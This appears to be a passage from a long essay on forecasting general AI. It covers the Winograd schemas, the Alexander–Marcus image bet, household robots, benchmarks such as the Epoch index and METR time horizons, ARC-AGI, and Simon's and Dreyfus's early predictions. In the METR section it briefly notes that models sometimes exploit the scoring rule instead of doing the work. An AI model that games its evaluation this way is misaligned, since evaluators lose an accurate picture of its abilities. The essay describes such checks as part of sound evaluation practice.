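Elazar and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from models without the extra training. When the researchers turned the test sentences into blanks to fill ("because the trophy is too ..."), these models did no better than chance under paired scoring. The researchers concluded that RoBERTa owed most of its success to the thousands of practice sentences. This explanation applies less clearly to GPT-3, which scored 88.3% in 2020 after seeing at most a few dozen examples, although its training text included some of the test questions. The high scores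 of 2019 were therefore weak evidence that models had common sense, but the low scores of 2016 had also been weak evidence of a lasting barrier.

### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to get stained-glass designs from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It drew most of the right things but combined them wrongly, a failure of compositionality, which is the ability to build a whole from its parts and the relations between them. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, perhaps within months. His post *My Bet*, from the same month, quotes a reader called Vitor, who objected that the failure showed the lack of an internal model of the world. Vitor called the problem "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI.

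They bet $100 on five scenes:

1. a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
2. a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
3. a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail, as digital art
4. an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
5. a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, in pixel art

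On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The pictures could show robots instead of people, because some models refused to draw humans. The writer Gwern would settle disputes.

| Date | Model | Judge | Scenes judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
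| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | none |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | Alexander | cat, llama, basketball |
| September 2022 | Imagen, reassessed | Surge AI | cat |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | cat, basketball |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | cat, llama, basketball |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | all five |

After three months Alexander announced victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. His readers objected, so Surge AI, a company that employs people to label data and rate AI output, had ten raters judge each picture. Nine accepted the best cat, but raters were evenly split over whether the llama had a bell on its tail. None thought any of the robots with basketballs looked like a farmer. Surge also asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures, and no one mentioned lipstick or a cathedral. Alexander, who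 knew the prompts, had judged the pictures more generously, and he agreed to wait.

Other forecasters also predicted success too early. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows 85 forecasters giving a 90% probability that a model would satisfy Surge's Edwin Chen by the end of 2023. But in January 2024, DALL-E 3 still omitted the bell from the llama's tail and the key from the raven's mouth.

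*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. That is much better than the bet required. A model that gets each scene right once in fifteen attempts has about an even chance of passing any one scene within ten tries, and about an even chance of winning the bet. A model that drew each scene correctly half the time would get all five right on the first try only about 3% of the time.

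Vitor was therefore wrong about these prompts. If drawing them had been as hard as building general AI, GPT-4o would have been a general AI, which neither side claimed.

### Marcus's reply and his earlier examples

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the Winograd history, has long criticized language models. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he accepts that Alexander won but denies that five prompts show mastery of compositionality. He argues that the prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data, and that developers can create extra training material for any known failure.

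Within minutes, Marcus had found new failures. GPT-4o failed four times to draw five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. In one attempt, the person had two arms and the bear had two heads. Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limitations inherent in language models.

Alexander himself found a failure with a prompt for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball, reading a newspaper and carrying a raven with a key. He compares the mistake to a person losing track of a long instruction after hearing it once. He expects it to disappear when models can draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

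Training on the published prompts can't explain all the improvement. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and that it did markedly better than DALL-E 2 in his informal testing. His stage prompt tests more than combining parts, because a five-legged dog goes against nearly every picture of a dog in the training data. But a person with a pencil could follow both men's harder prompts, so "mastered" was too strong in June 2025.

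Marcus had made a similar argument about text in January 2020. He gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences and collected its mistakes. In its completions, two trophies plus one made five, and someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. He concluded that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches".

In 2022 Alexander tried nine of these sentences on an advanced version of GPT-3, a larger model of the same kind. *My Bet* counts between five and seven of the answers as right, depending on how strictly they are graded. The model clearly got the sums, the hydrochloric acid, Hamburg and Mykonos right, but it still went wrong on a broken water bottle and on keys left in a pub. Alexander also tried similar new examples, in case OpenAI had patched the published ones, and found no sign that it had. Marcus had later found six other mistakes in the original GPT-3. The advanced version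 avoided four of them, and Alexander gave it half credit for a fifth.

Most of the 2020 examples had therefore stopped failing within two and a half years, without the change of approach that Marcus recommended. A current model would probably get the sums right, given the perfect addition scores in *Artificial Effort*. The keys example is less certain, partly because the sentence was a poor test. The 2022 model continued the sentence by putting the keys in a purse, but it answered correctly when Alexander asked directly where keys left on a table in a bar would be. Rerunning all nine examples as questions on a 2026 model would show whether any still fail.

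### The dishwasher

The other feat Yudkowsky's panel named was a robot putting away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The forecast that robots would not manage this within two years also held, and this failure has lasted much longer.

On 27 January 2026, Figure AI released a video of its humanoid robot unloading a dishwasher, putting the dishes in cabinets, reloading the machine and starting it. According to OODA Loop's *US’s Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, the robot performed 61 actions in four minutes without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates. If one filmed run counts, the feat came about nine years after the panel.

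Households cannot yet rely on robots to clean a kitchen. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, gave kitchen cleaning the second-lowest of five grades, "Significant limits in lab". The task included loading a dishwasher. Figure's robot could handle glasses, bowls and plates but not forks or knives, and the company had not shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Another company, Physical Intelligence, claimed that its robots had cleaned in homes they were not trained on, but no one had tested them with dried food or a nearly full dishwasher.

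Robots sold for housework in 2026 still depended on people. Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026) reports that Neo, advertised for jobs such as unloading the dishwasher, "still needs help". Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* explains that a person in a virtual-reality headset can control Neo remotely. For MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a reporter had a humanoid clean an apartment that October while operators controlled it from an office a few miles away. The company, Tau, offered the cleaning cheaply in exchange for the data.

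That need for data is one reason the problem has lasted. Chatbots learned from text that already existed, but there was no comparable record of how hard to press a mop or how to grip a cup. Physical work also leaves less room for error. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. Robots do much better when the task hardly varies. The start-up Gobano Robotics says its robot folded white towels in a French laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's pace.

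The dishwasher is weak evidence against general systems as defined here, because they need only do intellectual work. It is much stronger evidence under a definition that includes household chores. The frame problem is a failure that bears more directly on intellectual work, and it has lasted from 1969 to the car wash question of 2026.

### Why the list is a biased sample

These cases were not chosen at random, so they are weak evidence that failures in text and pictures disappear within about three years while physical ones last. People have more reason to write about a failure once it is solved, because the solution makes a good story and has a date. Alexander says that every time people have claimed AI could never do something without "real understanding", AI has gone on to do it. Testing that would require recording all such claims when people make them and following every one. Davis's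 list of commonsense benchmarks had 157 entries when Kocijan and colleagues wrote, and only a few became famous.

The way critics choose examples also makes later models look better. They publish the prompts that a model got wrong, and since a model's output varies between runs, some of those failures are bad luck. Suppose GPT-2 would have completed each of Marcus's nine sentences correctly 30% of the time (an invented figure). Running the same nine again on GPT-2 would then produce two or three successes without any progress. Alexander ran only the newer model, so his count of five to seven probably overstates the improvement somewhat.

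Searching for new failures has the opposite bias. A patient tester will eventually find a mistake in any system that sometimes makes them. Marcus says he found half a dozen clear counterexamples in less than an hour. That would be a useful measure if he also reported how many prompts had worked and how long the same search took with an older model.

Publishing a test changes what it measures. Levesque and his colleagues thought a large collection of text would not help a machine solve their schemas, provided no one had posted the answers online. The trophy sentence then appeared in hundreds of articles. Even when developers keep the exact questions out of the training data, they can train a model on thousands of similar ones, as happened with RoBERTa, and this raises its score just as acquiring common sense would.

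### Telling a patch from a general gain

A useful test would run the old and the new model on three sets of problems: the famous examples, fresh examples of the same form, and different tasks that need the same ability. The invented scores below show what each explanation predicts.

| Problems | Old model | New model, if it memorized the examples | New model, if it learned a narrow skill | New model, if the ability is general |
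|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous examples | 10% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Fresh examples, same form | 10% | 15% | 90% | 90% |
| Different tasks, same ability | 10% | 10% | 15% | 80% |

The old model's scores matter because fresh problems may be easier or harder than the famous ones. For the trophy sentence, the second row could be new pairs about a sofa and a lift. The third could test whether the model can plan how to load a van or explain what goes wrong in a video of someone packing. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the same facts about size apply in all these cases, and that a model trained to resolve pronouns may be able to use them only for that task.

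The fresh examples have to stay private until the test. Davis wrote 60 schemas in 2015 and still had not published them in 2022. Rewording old items is quicker, and *WinoWhat* (2025) does this with WinoGrande sentences, but a paraphrase may keep the clues that made the original easy. Paired scoring and the fragments with missing nouns help to expose such clues. People who judge the results should not know which model produced them, as when Surge's raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2.

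The evidence so far suggests that the 2022 version of GPT-3 had done more than memorize Marcus's examples, because it also succeeded on Alexander's new ones. RoBERTa had learned at least a narrow skill, but there was little evidence that it could use common sense elsewhere. GPT-4o's pictures are harder to classify, because it passed some new prompts and failed others, and no one chose those prompts systematically.

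To test a dishwasher robot, outsiders would choose the kitchen and the dishes, then count the breakages and the times a person had to step in. Digital Trends' *Flourish 1 promises to learn household chores in 30 minutes* asks for similar information about a $3,555 robot due to reach its first buyers in December 2026. The company's announcement did not establish which items the robot could handle safely or how often it would need help.

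## Which benchmarks track general capability

A forecaster who distrusts impressions of Siri can look at benchmarks instead. A benchmark has the same tasks and scoring rule for everyone who runs it, so every failure counts, including those that would attract no attention online. Testers can also run it on each year's best model rather than on the assistants on people's phones. But a benchmark may measure something much narrower than its name suggests, as the Winograd schemas did. A forecast about general systems needs benchmarks whose scores rise when a model gets better at most things and barely move when its developer has only trained it for the test.

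### The common factor in scores

Epoch AI found that models that do well on one benchmark, such as a mathematics test, usually do well on others, such as a coding test. It compared how more than a dozen benchmarks ranked the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks produce the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

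When scores are this closely related, one number can stand in for most of them. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. Suppose four models take three tests, with these invented results:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Computer use | Common factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | −41 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 | −29 |
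| C | 60 | 80 | 60 | +29 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 | +41 |

Every test has an average of 50 and the same spread, so we can work with each score's distance from 50. Mathematics correlates at 0.8 with both coding and computer use, which correlate at 0.6 with each other. The best weights are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 for each of the others. Model D's common factor is therefore 0.61 × 30 + 0.56 × 10 + 0.56 × 30, or about 41.

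This one number accounts for 82% of the variation in the table. We estimate a score by multiplying the number by the test's weight and adding 50, which gives D about 75 in mathematics and 73 in the other two tests. D actually scored 80 in mathematics, 60 in coding and 80 in computer use. The second component accounts for another 13% of the variation. It is a contrast between coding, where B and C do better than estimated, and computer use, where A and D do.

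Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same method to real scores. The first component captured about half the variation, with positive weights on tests as different as graduate-level science questions, programming and mathematics competitions. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, which take many steps with tools, and relatively bad at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

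The essay offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

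The difference matters for forecasting because a higher common factor predicts improvement on untested work in the deep world, but only on work that a developer has paid to improve in the contingent world. Even then, a rich company can pay for a lot of improvement.

Differences in release date also inflate the correlations. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks that include both models will rank them the same way, even if the benchmarks measure unrelated abilities. Similarly, cars made in 2020 have better brakes and better radios than cars made in 1970, though the two parts improved separately.

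A stronger test is whether the factor predicts results on different kinds of tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 publicly available models and found that a small number of underlying dimensions described their performance. Scores on simple question-and-answer benchmarks precisely predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, while users' impressions of chatbots have no comparable record of prediction.

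### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks wear out. Once the best models score close to 100%, the test no longer separates them, and scores on a harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which has the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

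where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A statistical procedure estimates all of these together from the scores of many models on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness, *a*, of 0.2 (both numbers are invented). Models with capability scores of 140, 150 and 160 should score about 12%, 50% and 88% on it. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and the same steepness, the model at 160 should score about 27%. Results from models tested on both benchmarks put the two on a common scale, so Epoch can compare an old model tested only on the easier one with a new model tested only on the harder one.

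The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the rest of the scale follows. These are some of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
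| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch later put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, at 167 on its index. The best score rose by less than 3 points in the fourteen months after GPT-4, then by 14 points in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI had trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Since the first such "reasoning models" in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Siri hardly changed between GPT-4's release and the summer of 2026, while the best score rose by 36 points.

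AI companies also compute their own versions of the index. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's unreleased ones, made that estimate.

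Outsiders can't fully check METR's findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The figure also covers only one company, and part of Anthropic's gain on the public index came from catching up with the leaders.

The index has its own weaknesses. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, so we can't say that a rise from 150 to 160 is the same improvement as one from 130 to 140. Epoch intends equal steps to be equally impressive but agrees that the numbers mean nothing in isolation. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

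Faults in the underlying benchmarks affect the index too. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, has one of the larger weights in the common factor. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that frontier models had been trained on some of its problems, which raises their scores. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers scores. Combining many benchmarks makes the index less sensitive to faults in any one, provided the faults don't all bias scores in the same direction.

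### METR's time horizon

A newcomer can't tell from an ECI of 160 what a model can do. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is based on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

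Next, METR connects the model to a harness, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring rule instead of doing the work. METR then fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%.

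Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the values for Claude Opus 4.6 from METR's data file in October 2026. The 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. A curve through those points predicts success on 66% of four-hour tasks and 91% of fifteen-minute tasks, so a model that completes half of 12-hour programming tasks could still fail one fifteen-minute task in eleven. Extended further, the curve reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

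The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work without help. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

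Here is the series so far, with the values up to GPT-5 from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
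| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week, with new tasks |

The last few values are much less certain than the first few. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so the interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

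On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the work-week figure for Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months, citing a report in The Information.

The choice of tasks affects even the well-measured values. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's file listed 49 minutes for the same model the following October.

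Critics of METR's chart object to more than its error bars. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that succeeding half the time is a low standard, and that the chart covers software rather than general intelligence. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

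METR concedes that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. These are good reasons not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of an employee's work, but weaker reasons to reject the trend. If METR's human testers all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon in the series would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend is misleading only if models are improving faster on clean tasks than on messy ones, and checking that requires other data.

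The horizon and the Epoch index also agree fairly well. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's 131 days. This isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch derived the five-point rule from models that METR had also tested. But combining benchmarks does seem to help. chrisg777's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the researchers behind the index got a worse fit when they predicted horizons from one benchmark at a time, with the typical benchmark explaining 62% of the variation.

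### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure an ability that solvers could not gain through practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use concepts that Chollet considered nearly innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He wrote 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private so that developers could not train on them.

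No program in the 2024 contest scored high enough for the main prize. Soon afterwards, an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a similar set of puzzles, but it ran without the contest's limit on computing power and cost nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

Melanie Mitchell's group then tested whether o3 and two other models had solved such puzzles in the way Chollet intended. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes how the group gave people and models a simpler version and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models received each grid as an array of numbers standing for colours, and some of their rules depended on the numbers. On a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes,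 for example, Gemini's rule used numerical properties of the colour codes, which a person looking at the picture would not see.

Mitchell argues that most AI benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the broader ability they are named after. In her experiment, models sometimes exploited the colour codes, so their scores overstated what they had learned about shapes, but in most of their correct answers they had found the intended rule. The scores could also be too low. When given pictures, the models did badly overall, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

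ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. People could solve all of them, but the best frontier model that spring scored 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In less than six months, the 0.5% score had become poor evidence of a deep barrier. This rapid improvement doesn't show that Astra is a general system, and ARC Prize did not claim that it was.

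ARC Prize published a second score for Astra on the same day, 99.9%, after testing the same model with a different harness, the software around the model. This harness used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to a model as it works. The earlier 62.7% came from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models. In a long game, a model can easily lose track of what it has learned about the rules unless the harness keeps that information in context.

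The standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, since both faced the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant to what AI systems can do, as long as the harness would also help with other long tasks. A memory feature that OpenAI's customers can use for any job is part of the system's general ability, but one that worked only for these games would be closer to the hand-entered knowledge in the 2016 Winograd programs. The 37-point gap came from software around the model, so a low benchmark score, like a bad answer from Siri, may be due more to that software than to the model.

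### Everyday tasks and real jobs

METR's tasks are mostly programming and ARC's are puzzles, so neither is much like booking travel, filling in a form or moving figures between two spreadsheets. OSWorld 2.0 is closer to such work, and nearly half of its shortest tasks, which take a person under half an hour, were hard for agents. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts 87% success on half-hour software tasks. The comparison is loose because the models and the scoring differ, but METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential trends in other domains, though they start from different levels.

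Epoch's component analysis supports the same conclusion. The common factor is made up mostly of twelve benchmarks, none of which tests ordinary computer use. The original OSWorld and two similar tests appear instead in the second component, with the opposite sign to the hardest mathematics tests. A rising index is therefore better evidence of progress on science questions and code than on the everyday tasks people give an assistant.

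Work that needs judgment has lagged as well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two tests from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit Karpathy's point that developers can most easily train models on work a computer can check.

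AI companies' records of their own staff's work are perhaps the best evidence about real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. But the rate varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

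In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from these figures and similar ones from Google that the benchmark trends are badly misleading. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in their favour, and agents at Google only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

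Some of that gap comes from differences in how well people know the project. METR's testers start each task without that background, as a new contractor would, and an expert who knows the project may do the same task up to ten times faster. A job that OpenAI records as 16 minutes might therefore count as more than two hours on METR's scale. Even after that adjustment, a gap of a factor of three or four remains.

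Naam's claim about growth is the more important one, because a trend that holds only for benchmarks would be a poor guide to general systems. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Fitting a curve of METR's type to the two success rates for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The same calculation for October gives about 2 hours 15 minutes and 16 minutes. This is crude, because it extrapolates from two figures to tasks much shorter than the ones they describe, and OpenAI's staff may have changed what they gave the agents. If it is roughly right, the length of task that agents complete half the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly changed.

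So Naam is right about dependable work, but the agents did improve quickly at tasks they could sometimes do. The difference between sometimes succeeding and being dependable may also help explain why people's impressions of AI vary so much. A programmer who can run an agent three times and keep the best result benefits from every increase in the 50% horizon, while someone who asks an assistant to set an alarm needs it to work the first time.

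### What trends have predicted

Simple extrapolation has done well over short periods. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 155.1 that December gives 162.5 for the day in June 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The exact match is luck, given an uncertainty of about three points either way, but no one could have made a comparable forecast from using Alexa.

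Extrapolation has failed when developers found a new way to improve models. A forecast that applied the old pace of 8 points a year to GPT-4o in May 2024 would have predicted a score of about 145 by June 2026, which is 17 points too low. By the five-point rule, it would have underestimated task length by more than three doublings.

Forecasts based on time-horizon trends have mostly been too low. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend up to 2025 implied a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Astra comfortably passed that if the work-week figure is right. Another group measured horizons for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning and, using data up to April 2026, predicted that these horizons would exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to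 40 minutes, more than a year before that date.

Forecasts based only on a model's size or the computing power used to train it have a worse record. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced in February 2025 as its largest chat model yet, scored 137.6 on the Epoch index. The reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and the small o3-mini scored 141.5. Size also poorly predicted which models would pass the car wash test.

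Scale alone is an imperfect predictor of capability, partly because software keeps improving. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same level of capability, so a forecaster who knows next year's computing budget still has to estimate how much software will improve. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Ruan's results suggest that scale predicts capability better within one family of models, because families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability.

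Forecasters can't get a date for general systems from a trend in benchmark scores, because no one knows what ECI score or time horizon such a system would have. They have to assume how far AI performance on the work that is hardest to check lags behind its performance on programming, and whether that gap is closing. Repeating METR's test of whether models can design a useful evaluation would help to measure the gap. The only result so far is a zero, which is about equally consistent with a gap that closes in two years and one that lasts for decades.

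## Historical precedents in AI and other technologies

People who can't predict from test scores when general systems will arrive often turn to history. Sceptics cite early successes in AI that led to little further progress. Their opponents cite the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor, which experts dismissed only a few years before someone built one. Most of these stories are roughly true, but several have changed in the retelling in ways that affect what we can learn from them about AI.

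### Simon's predictions and the monkey in the tree

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a philosopher's paper for the RAND Corporation, compared these predictions with what programs could do by 1965.

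Simon had some reason for optimism. A program at Los Alamos had already played legal chess on a six-by-six board and beaten a beginner. Simon then wrote a chess program with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, and in 1958 they claimed that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give them the problem-solving power they needed. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat their program in 35 moves. Dreyfus thought the only progress in nine years was the move to a full-sized board, on which computers played badly.

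He found the same pattern in machine translation. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five government agencies spent about $16 million on the field over the next ten years without getting good translations. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who reviewed this work, explained that researchers had solved many problems quickly and assumed that a finished system was close, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

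Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, credits Bar-Hillel with the term "first-step fallacy". She also quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said that calling such programs progress toward AI was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Each branch does bring the monkey closer to the moon, but climbing stops working at the treetop, and the monkey can't tell from the lower branches how tall the tree is.

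Dreyfus thought this progress would soon reach a limit because the successful programs worked on problems in which a few explicit rules defined everything that mattered, as in checkers. In everyday problems, unexpected facts can matter. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past races, but the result may depend on whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner or the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A program could never finish checking every fact of this sort, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. This difficulty is close to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described four years later.

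Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A year earlier, an automatic theorem prover had settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra since the 1930s. Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's dates, but he also classed guessing riddles and translating natural language in context as "totally intractable" for digital computers, and thought progress would require machines of an entirely different sort. Language models running on digital computers now do both tasks.

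Dreyfus came closer to describing later AI when he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who imagined a computer whose single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This describes neural networks fairly well, although they run on ordinary digital chips. Simon extrapolated from the successes of the programs he knew and Dreyfus from their failures, but a different technique eventually handled language.

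### Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3

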